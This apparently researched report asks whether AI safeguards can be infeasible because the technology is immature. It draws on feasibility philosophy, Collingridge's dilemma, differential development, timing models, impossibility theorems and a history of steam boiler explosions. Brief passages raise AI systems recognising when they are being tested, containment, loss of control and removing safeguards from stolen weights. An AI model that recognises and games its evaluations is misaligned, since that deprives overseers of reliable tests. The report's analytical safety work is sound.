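# Whether technological immaturity can make AI safety measures infeasible even when risks are foreseen

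## What it means for a safety measure to be technically infeasible

AI safety aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Many disputes in the field are about whether companies and governments care enough about a risk to spend money on it or slow down. But even those who care a great deal may have no effective measure against it.

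Technological immaturity makes a safety measure infeasible when someone has credibly predicted a danger and the people able to act on the prediction want to prevent the harm, but the technical means of preventing it do not exist by the time the danger arrives. This definition excludes harms that come as a surprise, as well as cases where the state of the technology may make no difference because the people able to act do not want to prevent the harm.

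*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) makes a cautious version of this claim about AI. It says that some open problems in AI safety may need leaps of progress, so nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. A safeguard is ready in time only if developing it takes no longer than the lead time, the period between a credible warning and the arrival of the danger.

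### Some terms from AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers train it on large amounts of data, which produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them can use it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

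Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so people can't tell what the model will do just by reading them. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this chain of thought offers less direct evidence. Both are relevant to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

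A safeguard is any technical measure that lowers the chance or severity of a harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already make safety cases, and Bengio and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that frontier developers should carry the same burden of proof.

### Foreseeing a danger in outline and foreseeing its mechanism

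Foreseeing a danger in outline means knowing roughly what could go wrong and how bad it could be, which is enough for a credible warning. A safeguard usually also requires foreseeing at least part of the danger's mechanism, which means knowing how the harm would come about in enough detail for an engineer to design something to stop it.

AI researchers have known the outline of several dangers for some time, and a group of them published a list of concrete safety problems in 2016. But Bengio and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had warned of extreme risks without agreeing on how those risks arise or how to manage them. Researchers could explain in general why a system might end up with a goal nobody intended. The reward signal in training usually fails to capture everything the developers want, and the training data never cover every situation. Developers cannot use that explanation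 to predict which unintended goal a particular model will have, or when it will show. Testing cannot reliably fill this gap, because current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out.

Older industries often learned from accidents how to turn the outline of a safety measure into a working mechanism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough for AI, since some harms could be irreversible and capabilities may improve "potentially before adequate safeguards exist". Policymakers face the same difficulty, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rules made before there is enough evidence may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for the evidence may allow serious harm.

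An old warning is weaker proof of foresight than it looks, because it can show that people knew enough to worry about a risk without showing that they knew how to build a safeguard.

### Four reasons a foreseen danger goes unmitigated

When people saw a danger coming and the harm happened anyway, the safeguard that would have stopped it was in one of four conditions.

- A missing safeguard is one that nobody yet knows how to build.
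- An unproven safeguard exists, but nobody can yet show that it works where it matters. A good deal of present AI safety technology seems to belong here. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) credits technical safeguards with reducing specific vulnerabilities and calls their overall effectiveness uncertain. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.
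- An unaffordable safeguard works, at a cost its users will not or cannot bear. AI researchers call this cost a safety tax, and it need not be money. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, the higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to skip it and proceed unsafely.
- An unused safeguard works at a bearable cost, and nobody applied it.

Whether a safety technique is too burdensome to use or has simply been left unused depends on how one measures its alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which presents a method of adding synthetic data to a model's early training to make it better behaved, measures this tax by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much general capability the model loses. If both are small, a developer who skips the technique has left it unused. As they grow, it becomes fair to call the technique too burdensome, but there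 is no sharp threshold.

Public health planners divide the burden of disease in almost the same way. In 1996 the World Health Organization proposed splitting it into four parts: what current treatment already averts, what better-run health services could avert, what could be averted only with existing treatments that are not cost-effective, and what no existing treatment can avert. The last three correspond to unused, unaffordable and missing safeguards. The scheme has no category for unproven safeguards, perhaps because planners expect clinical trials to have settled whether a treatment works.

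Hacking and Cleary (2016), in *Setting priorities in health research*, applied an amended version to tuberculosis in South Africa. They put the burden at about 1.01 million disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death). They estimated that better efficiency could avert 96.3% of it and that only 0.009% was beyond existing treatments. Taken at face value, these figures imply that almost all of the burden was due to not using safeguards that already existed.

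The figures are uncertain, though, in a way that matters for AI too. Hacking and Cleary estimated what existing treatments could not avert by assuming that South Africa could match both Monaco's rate of tuberculosis and Kiribati's severity per patient, the lowest values of any country in their data. Their efficiency figure comes from a 27-fold gap in outcome-weighted cost per patient between South Africa and Namibia, which also had the heaviest tuberculosis burden of all the countries they compared. If they had assumed that South Africa could achieve less, they would have moved much of the burden out of the "unused" category.

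They also found a flaw in the original scheme. Its parts can add up to more than 100%, because better services and expensive treatments could each avert the same illness. AI safeguards overlap in the same way. One danger may be preventable both by a safeguard that doesn't exist yet and by one that exists but isn't used. Technological immaturity explains the harm only if no available safeguards, alone or combined, would have prevented it.

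*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates problems where scientific or technical consensus is lacking from those where consensus exists but implementation falls short. A third class covers practices that conflict with established risk management. The paper distinguishes these problems because they need different responses. Stricter inspection cannot enforce the use of a safeguard that has not been developed, and more research will not help if the safeguard exists but is not being used.

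### The sorting test

A single question does most of the sorting: would the people responsible have prevented the harm if all of them had wanted to?

The test borrows from philosophers' work on feasibility. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood made this more exact by defining feasibility as a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying" (quoted in *Feasibility*, a 2016 Oxford working paper). Southwood illustrates this in *The feasibility issue* with the Australian government. Processing refugees in Australia is feasible because the government could do it, even though it is strongly disposed not to try. The government could not eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried, so that is infeasible.

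Suppose a company releases a frontier model that is very good at writing software. Security researchers had warned for two years that criminals would use such a model to break into hospital computers, and after the release criminals do so. What went wrong depends on which safeguard could have prevented the break-ins.

Perhaps the safeguard required removing the ability to break into computers from the model's weights while keeping the ability to repair them, and no researcher knew how to do that. In that case, the company could not have built the safeguard by the release date, however willing it was.

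Or perhaps the company had a filter for suspicious requests. It had caught everything the testers tried, but the testers were a dozen employees with two weeks, and nobody knew how well it would work against professionals. With enough goodwill the company would have installed it, and it might have worked. But the filter was unproven, because the company could not have known whether it would work when it had to decide.

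A third possibility is that a security specialist could have read every answer before the customer saw it. This would have stopped the attacks, but each answer would have taken a day and cost more than customers would pay, so the safeguard was unaffordable. Finally, the company may have owned a cheap tool for rejecting accounts with a record of fraud. The criminals may all have used such accounts, and the launch team may never have switched the tool on. That safeguard was unused, and the company could have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

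Missing and unproven safeguards both count as technological immaturity, because people lack either the safeguard itself or the technical ability to tell whether it works. Unused safeguards do not count, because people fail to use them for lack of will, attention or organisation.

The unaffordable safeguard is a borderline case, because whether it counts as infeasible depends on how strongly the test assumes the company wants it. A company willing to pay any price would have hired the specialists, which makes the failure look like one of will. Southwood supports that reading, arguing that being infeasible is different from being extremely costly, because a costly option, unlike an infeasible one, can still deserve consideration when the alternatives are worse.

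People use "infeasible" more loosely in ordinary speech. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, cites a former Indian civil servant who said that India could not feasibly go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because doing so with the technology of the day would hurt its growth. He was describing an unaffordable safeguard and attributing its cost to the state of technology. His reasoning has some merit, because research often makes expensive safeguards cheap. In the hospital example, a reliable automatic reviewer would do the specialists' job for a fraction of the cost. It is probably sensible to count an unaffordable safeguard as immature to the extent that better technology would lower its cost, and to say so each time.

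The test has weaknesses. Southwood describes someone who would succeed if he tried but is psychologically incapable of trying, such as a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish keeps him from saving a drowning man. The test also has trouble with groups, because each member may be able to do its part while the members remain unable to act together. This is often true of competing companies, since each might accept a safety tax if its rivals did, but none will go first. Wiens would count such limits on motivation as real limits on feasibility, and he is surely right if the question is what will actually happen. The test has the narrower use of finding out whether technology was the obstacle. This requires imagining away the other obstacles, including some that may be just as hard to remove.

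It also matters when the imagined goodwill begins. If it begins on the day of release, the company in the example can use only the safeguards that already exist, but if it begins with the warning two years earlier, the company could have paid for research that might have produced a missing safeguard in time. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and noted that many of the open problems had received comparatively little work. Some of today's technological immaturity may therefore result from earlier indifference. The claim that a measure was infeasible is strongest where even an all-out effort from the first credible warning would have come too late.

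### "Not yet possible" and "never possible"

"Infeasible" can mean that nobody can do something yet or that nobody ever will. Wiens distinguishes the two by tying feasibility to the technological, financial, institutional and motivational resources available. People can expand these resources by investing some of them, for example by spending money on research, so a safeguard that is infeasible today may become feasible later. No investment can change logic or the laws of nature.

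A safeguard is technologically immature if it cannot do the job yet but could later, in which case delay can help. If it is impossible in principle, as *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues about guarantees of safety for highly capable AI, the choice is between limiting what the systems can do and accepting the risk.

It is unclear whether making advanced AI safe is already feasible, not yet feasible, or impossible. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes the AI developer Anthropic as saying that the difficulty of building advanced AI that is broadly safe could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". A safeguard that is not yet feasible for a company could also be feasible for a government. She cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible for companies without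 government help.

### Infeasible only if the technology goes ahead

A safeguard is needed only if the system is built, so calling one infeasible means that it is infeasible if development goes ahead on roughly the expected schedule. The sorting test needs the same condition. Without it, almost any harm from AI would count as a failure of will, because if everyone had wanted to prevent the harm, they could have chosen not to build the system.

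Some authors want to keep open the option of not building a system, as a safeguard. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, recommends that its leaders stay ready to abandon the goal of building it quickly if the evidence shows this cannot be done safely. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to halt development until adequate protections are ready. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, however, rejects the proposal to build only AI at the level of 2010. It considers the safety tax prohibitive, because more capable systems bring such large benefits that many actors would build them anyway.

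Holding back may also require technology, because a country that holds back will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes substantial political will and estimates how far each verification method is from use. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, given access, but the large majority of the methods would first need years of research and development.

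## Theory: why a danger can arrive before its safeguard

Verification is one tool that people already know they want but will have to wait for. The best-known theory of why societies fail to control new technologies is mainly about a different problem, ignorance. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it in a way that avoids them. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can still steer a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow".

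*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

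To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Later writers often repeat this advice, but Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that those writers undervalue his other remedies. One was to keep several technical options open, for example by building many small units instead of a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

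Croy makes a good criticism of Collingridge's advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, and that many technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already fixed in place.

### The case the dilemma omits

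If prediction comes in degrees, a third case is possible. People may foresee a danger while the technology is still easy to steer, but be unable to prevent it because nobody has invented the means. They have both the knowledge Collingridge's early regulators lack and the freedom to act that his late regulators have lost. They could slow the technology down or give it up, but they can't keep it and avoid the harm.

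Collingridge's second condition allows for this case, since it requires only that a harmless version be possible. But he argues that change becomes impossible because a technology grows entrenched, and a safeguard can be missing from the first day, before the technology becomes entrenched. The law professor Edward Parson gives a wider account in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government could have the last three but lack technical competency.

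Parson looked at which risks industrial democracies have managed well. Most of the successes involved new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as a new kind of engine that emitted a known pollutant. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the ways a disaster could happen were harder to analyse, but a small number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. AI doesn't fit either pattern well. Parson lists it among technologies so loosely defined that their harms depend heavily on who uses them and how, which makes it hard to know what to control.

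One can also describe the third case as a race. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a capability–control gap as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The worry is that the first term grows faster than the second. Faster growth alone does not show that safeguards are inadequate, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control starts at 100 and gains 5 a year, while capability starts at 40 and gains 15. Capability overtakes control only after six years. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so the formula is a way of stating the question, and the answer depends on the starting positions as well as the speeds.

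### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If a danger would arrive before its safeguard, one response is to try to reverse the order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold among many independent countries with limited surveillance. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps which comes first. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

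In Bostrom's main example of a foreseen danger without a safeguard, a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. Experts can already predict that making destructive self-copying devices with it will be much easier than making a defence that works against all of them. Other laboratories will soon have the machine too. Bostrom concluded that the only option would be to stop the machine from spreading, by force if necessary, until reliable defences were in place.

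People who accept the principle can still disagree about which order is best. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could shorten the wait for defences against the self-copying devices. Someone who considers superintelligence the greater danger could want nanotechnology to come first.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea as a tool for governments and research funders. They recommend looking across a portfolio of technologies for chances to reduce a specific risk by changing their relative timing, for example by delaying or halting a technology that increases the risk or bringing forward one that reduces it. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains the kinds of technology worth bringing forward. Safety technologies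 modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a coal power station. Defensive technologies reduce the damage it does without changing it. Substitutes, such as clean energy, provide the same benefit with less risk.

All this requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to have some power over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and Sandberg's account suggests when. Encryption is a favourable case. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, but organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency are working on replacements, which they can do before such a machine exists because they know what the attack would consist of.

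AI is a less favourable case for this approach, which Sandberg considers weaker for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. He also agrees with earlier work on technological fixes that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing standardised technical core. If the solution needs entirely new tools, they may come too late or not at all. It seems to follow that money can more reliably improve an unproven safeguard than produce one that does not yet exist. Sandberg still thinks the order matters a great deal for AI, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe.

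The approach has one practical advantage over restraint, which is that a single willing funder can start work on a safeguard, while restraint can fail if a single developer refuses to join in. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by at least a decade, but adds that they are poor guides to how much funding can speed things up because they consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

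### What early work can do

To have a safeguard ready in time, people have to start before the dangerous system exists, when it isn't obvious what they should do. The philosopher Toby Ord considered this problem for risks to humanity's survival in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form or the best way to tackle it. A researcher who spends a decade making one type of AI safer may find that it was the wrong type, or that other people would have done the work anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

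Other kinds of work do more good when they start early, including changing a movement's direction, acquiring skills and recruiting people. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. All three remain useful even if the danger turns out to be different from what people expected.

Ord's last consideration was serial depth. Some work has to happen in stages, so hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Builders, for example, must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Deep research may be similar. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others, and noted that the examples in business writing seemed to cover a couple of years at most.

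So he recommended building general resources first and leaving most direct research on particular risks until later. Exceptions included early research that people might need to find out whether a risk is credible, or to make the field respectable enough to attract other scientists. In this report's terms, early work can shorten the time needed to build a safeguard, though it often cannot build the safeguard itself.

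The advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, so his reasoning now favours direct research more than it did when he wrote. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that the evidence is too thin for anyone to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

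### A simple timing model

A small model makes it easier to see how lead time, delay and research speed interact. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a safeguard needs T years of work, where T is equally likely to be any value between 2 and 12. The danger arrives in 4 years. The safeguard is ready in time if T is at most 4, which has a probability of (4 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 20%.

| Change to the model | Largest T that is still in time | Chance of being ready |
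|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 20% |
| The danger comes two years later | 6 years | 40% |
| All research goes twice as fast | 8 years | 60% |
| Half the work goes twice as fast and half cannot speed up | 5⅓ years | 33% |
| Two-year delay, and half the work goes twice as fast | 8 years | 60% |

The fourth row shows how much depends on the slowest part of the work. Half of the work still takes T/2 years and the other half now takes T/4, so the total is three quarters of T. Even if the faster half took no time, the chance would rise only to 60%. Experiments that have to run for months could belong to the half that won't speed up, and so could Ord's successive stages. The same limit would apply if AI systems automated safety research.

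Starting two years earlier has the same effect as a two-year delay if the early years are as productive as the later ones. If they are only a tenth as productive, they add the equivalent of a fifth of a year, and the chance rises from 20% to 22%.

The exact date of the danger matters less than one might expect. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 8 years, so the average is still 4 years, the chance of being ready is 22.5%.

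Some of the model's other simplifications are more serious. It treats a safeguard as either ready or not, although a partly finished one may prevent some of the harm. It also counts a safeguard as ready once somebody has built it, although showing that it works may take years more. Finally, it assumes that safety research continues at full speed during the delay. If researchers can make progress only by studying the newest AI systems, slowing AI development slows their research too, and in the extreme case the delay doesn't help and the chance stays at 20%.

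The model also assumes that nothing goes wrong during the wait. Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 10% risk of catastrophe in each of 4 years, and that a slower pace cuts the yearly risk to 6% but doubles the time. Slowing down then raises the total risk from 34% to 39%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pacing of AI in much more detail, reports a similar result for the case where safety research is a quarter as productive as in the paper's main version. In that case, slowing development to keep risk under a ceiling raised the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The exact figure deserves little weight because the comparison depends on how one defines the hazard. But the mechanism is sound, so a delay is more valuable when people use it productively.

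### Whether some safeguards are impossible in principle

In the timing model, every safeguard is at most twelve years away. But some may be impossible. If a safeguard had a one-in-four chance of being impossible, the first two figures in the table would fall to 15% and 30%.

People who argue that safe AI is impossible often appeal to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

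Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever produce a harmful output. For any harmless program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, produces a harmful output. Checking the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

This limit applies to checking arbitrary programs, which a developer doesn't have to do. A program that prints a zero and stops, for example, will clearly never print anything else. Much larger proofs are also possible. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the small core of an operating system, met its specification, which they could do because they wrote the code with the proof in mind. A checker can also reject any program it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem doesn't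 rule this out, though the checker will reject some safe programs.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the development of trustworthy AI into specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification and verifying that it does. Rice's theorem applies only to verification, and only when the design is unrestricted. Today's frontier models are hard to verify for other reasons. Developers train them without requiring that anyone be able to prove things about the resulting weights, and nobody has written "do no serious harm" as a precise specification. Both problems seem due more to immaturity than to impossibility, although it is hard to be sure about the specification.

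*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, sorts impossibility theorems by mechanism. Some, like Rice's, come from the limits of deduction. Others come from the limits of learning from finite evidence, from trade-offs between goals that cannot all hold at once, or from problems that would take too long to compute. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also find that some theorems are too specific, or rest on assumptions that limit where they apply.

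That conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Aviation has no 100% guarantees either, and its safety cases don't include any. An argument against guarantees, like the one in *The Alignment Trap*, could be correct and still leave room for a safeguard that is good enough. How reliable the safeguard must be depends on how many tasks the system performs and what a failure would do. A system that fails once in a million tasks will fail about a thousand times in a billion, which might be tolerable if the failures are spelling mistakes but would not be if they are attacks on power grids.

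### How hard alignment might be

Since the theorems do not settle the question, people have to plan without knowing how difficult alignment is. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through a safety failure. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that could succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so the only safe course is not to build it.

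The value of extra time depends heavily on which scenario holds. Suppose each has a probability of one third, which is another invented number, and the timing model applies to the intermediate one. The safeguard is certain to be ready in the optimistic scenario and certain not to be in the pessimistic one, so the overall chance that it is ready is 40%. A two-year delay raises that chance to about 47%, and the whole gain comes from the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, a delay can still postpone the danger, and it gives people longer to discover that they should stop.

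Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good safety results on today's models are weaker evidence about future systems than they appear.

### Can people learn safety without the real system?

Someone could use that warning to argue against preparing in advance at all. If weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones, perhaps people can learn to make a system safe only by working on that system, as engineers learned about steam boilers from ones that exploded. On this view, the safeguard could never have been ready beforehand, so there is no point in regretting that it wasn't.

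The objection has some force. If even the last month of work on the safeguard requires the finished system, the safeguard cannot be ready when the system is, whether or not the system is delayed or the research goes faster.

But it is too sweeping. People are already developing quantum-safe encryption, even though the machine it must withstand does not yet exist, because the facts they need are about the attack. For AI, much depends on how gradually capabilities grow. Sandberg points out that when a technology improves in small steps, people can scale up their experience with earlier versions, and he thought it very foreseeable that large language models would enable new kinds of scam. A safety method that works on this year's model may also work on next year's. It is most likely to fail where the new model can do something its predecessors could not, such as recognising when it is being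 tested.

A developer can study a new system in a laboratory before exposing the public to it, and could use that time for safety work that requires the actual system. The laboratory must still be able to contain the system from the first day, so containment is a safeguard that has to be ready in advance. It may be easier to build than other safeguards, though, and developers can practise it on weaker models.

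Learning from accidents after release is worse because some of them may be irreversible. Parson observes that letting controls lag behind and then catch up counts as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", so that nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime. Bostrom ruled out waiting for a demonstration of an existential danger because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe. It would be reckless to plan on learning about a loss of control from a system in use, even though people can reasonably learn about customer-service errors that way.

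### Can society adapt to what it cannot prevent?

Another objection is that even if developers can't make their models safe, this matters less than it seems, because people already live with many technologies that nobody has made harmless. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Society can do this by making a harmful use harder or more expensive, stopping it from succeeding, or limiting the damage afterwards.

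A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company could defend against this without any change to the AI model. It could make employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It could even plant false documents, so that a thief doesn't know which to believe.

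Bernardi and colleagues also argue that safeguards on models will become less adequate, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and a company's claim two years later to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. With so many developers, some will leave safeguards off, and even a developer with a perfect alignment method could not make the others use it. Small teams that have a model's weights can also often remove its safeguards cheaply.

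This objection defeats some claims of infeasibility. If a company could have prevented a theft by requiring a second approval, it left a safeguard unused. The sorting test gives the same result whether that safeguard belonged to the victim or to the AI developer.

However, adaptation also takes time. Some of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest are technical, such as AI-assisted cyber defence and tools for detecting AI-generated content, and these can be missing or unproven too. Institutions also take time to adapt. Starting late can still do some good, and *Differential technology development* (2022), the first version of the proposal by Sandbrink and colleagues, accepts that speeding up protective technologies may help even when a harmful one has already spread widely. But two years' warning is not much time to replace the software in every hospital and power station.

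Adaptation works best where harms are limited and repeated, so that people can see what happened and recover before the next one. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers as well as to crime and election manipulation, but they offer these examples as illustrations and do not claim that the measures would be enough. With Bostrom's self-copying devices, limiting the damage afterwards would be impossible, because a single release could destroy the biosphere.

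## Historical cases in which a technology spread before its safeguard existed

Steam boilers, networked computers and nuclear weapons all spread after somebody had warned of the danger. In each case, the reason people did not use a safeguard changed as the technology aged. They might have had no safeguard, lacked proof that it worked, been unable to afford it or not bothered to use it.

### High-pressure steam boilers

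In the late eighteenth century, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built steam engines that ran at low pressures of 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist specialising in safety, tells the story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

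Boulton and Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built high-pressure engines. In September 1803 a boiler exploded at Greenwich. According to the historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy trained to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Even this early accident therefore happened on an engine that already had a safeguard.

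Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam slowed its adoption in England but did not stop it. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were misreporting an explosion in newspapers and private letters. He had some reason for suspicion, since they sold the rival engine. Leveson thinks events proved Watt right, but Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, are less sure. They note that in the early years of American steamboats, low-pressure boilers injured more people than high-pressure ones. This compares total injuries, not rates, so it does not refute Watt, but it suggests that people understood neither kind of boiler well.

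Engineers had quickly learned how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder and how strong the engine's parts were. They knew much less about the boiler, including how pressure built up in it, how corrosion affected it and why it burst. They also did not understand metal fatigue. Thomson (2013) explains in *Learning from Ignorance* that each cycle of pressure does a little damage, until the metal fails at a load it has often carried before. Rivet holes and sharp corners make this worse by concentrating the stress. The engineer Edward Marten described the effect from practice in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), noting that the flat bottoms of some older boilers flexed with every change of pressure, which weakened the iron around the edge until the bottom tore off.

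In the meantime, boiler makers added a safety valve, which lets steam out when the pressure gets too high, and a lead plug meant to melt when the boiler overheats. But explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, this was because the designers did not understand what went on inside a boiler and had assumed that operators would be careful and competent. In fact, operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

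Marten's records suggest that both reasons mattered. By 1866 he had collected 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and he could assign a cause to 649 of them. In 137 cases the pressure had risen too high, for instance because someone had wedged the safety valve shut or put too much weight on it. In another 145 the boiler had worn out or corroded. A working safety valve gives little protection against the second kind, because a badly corroded boiler can burst at its normal pressure, before the valve opens. Marten thought many of the recorded causes were wrong, and he was chief engineer of a company that inspected boilers, so the exact split may be unreliable.

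#### The American investigation

Steamboats on American rivers had some of the worst accidents. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. A later historian put the deaths at about 3,270.

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, began to investigate boiler explosions. After an explosion that year killed perhaps sixty people near Memphis, the Treasury paid for the experiments, which Alexander Dallas Bache had estimated would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes this as the first time the federal government advanced money for private research.

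The investigators tested the theories of the day with two boilers they had built, a small glass one that let them watch the water and a larger iron one. One respected engineer held that if the metal became too hot, any water added would turn instantly into steam and burst the boiler. When the investigators added water, the pressure fell. Rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, so the team took boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure slowly until the boilers exploded. They also disproved a theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited.

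The investigators also found a fault in a safeguard that many people had thought was proven. French law required steamboat boilers to carry a piece of fusible alloy that would melt at a set temperature and open a hole or sound an alarm. The investigators discovered that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, so that it no longer worked as intended. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube, which let the heat in and kept the pressure out.

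The institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837, but its findings spread slowly. Langlois and colleagues note that only 500 separate copies of the report were printed and that few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. As late as 1866, Marten found an English jury blaming an explosion on the decomposition of steam. Although the knowledge needed to build the safeguard existed by 1840, a boatman who had never heard of the experiments was hardly closer to having it than he had been in 1830.

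#### The two steamboat acts

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed more than 150 people. Within three months Congress, which had ignored the institute's advice, passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and to pay each inspector five dollars. The inspector had to state whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act included no method for determining this. An explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, though in practice few people sued.

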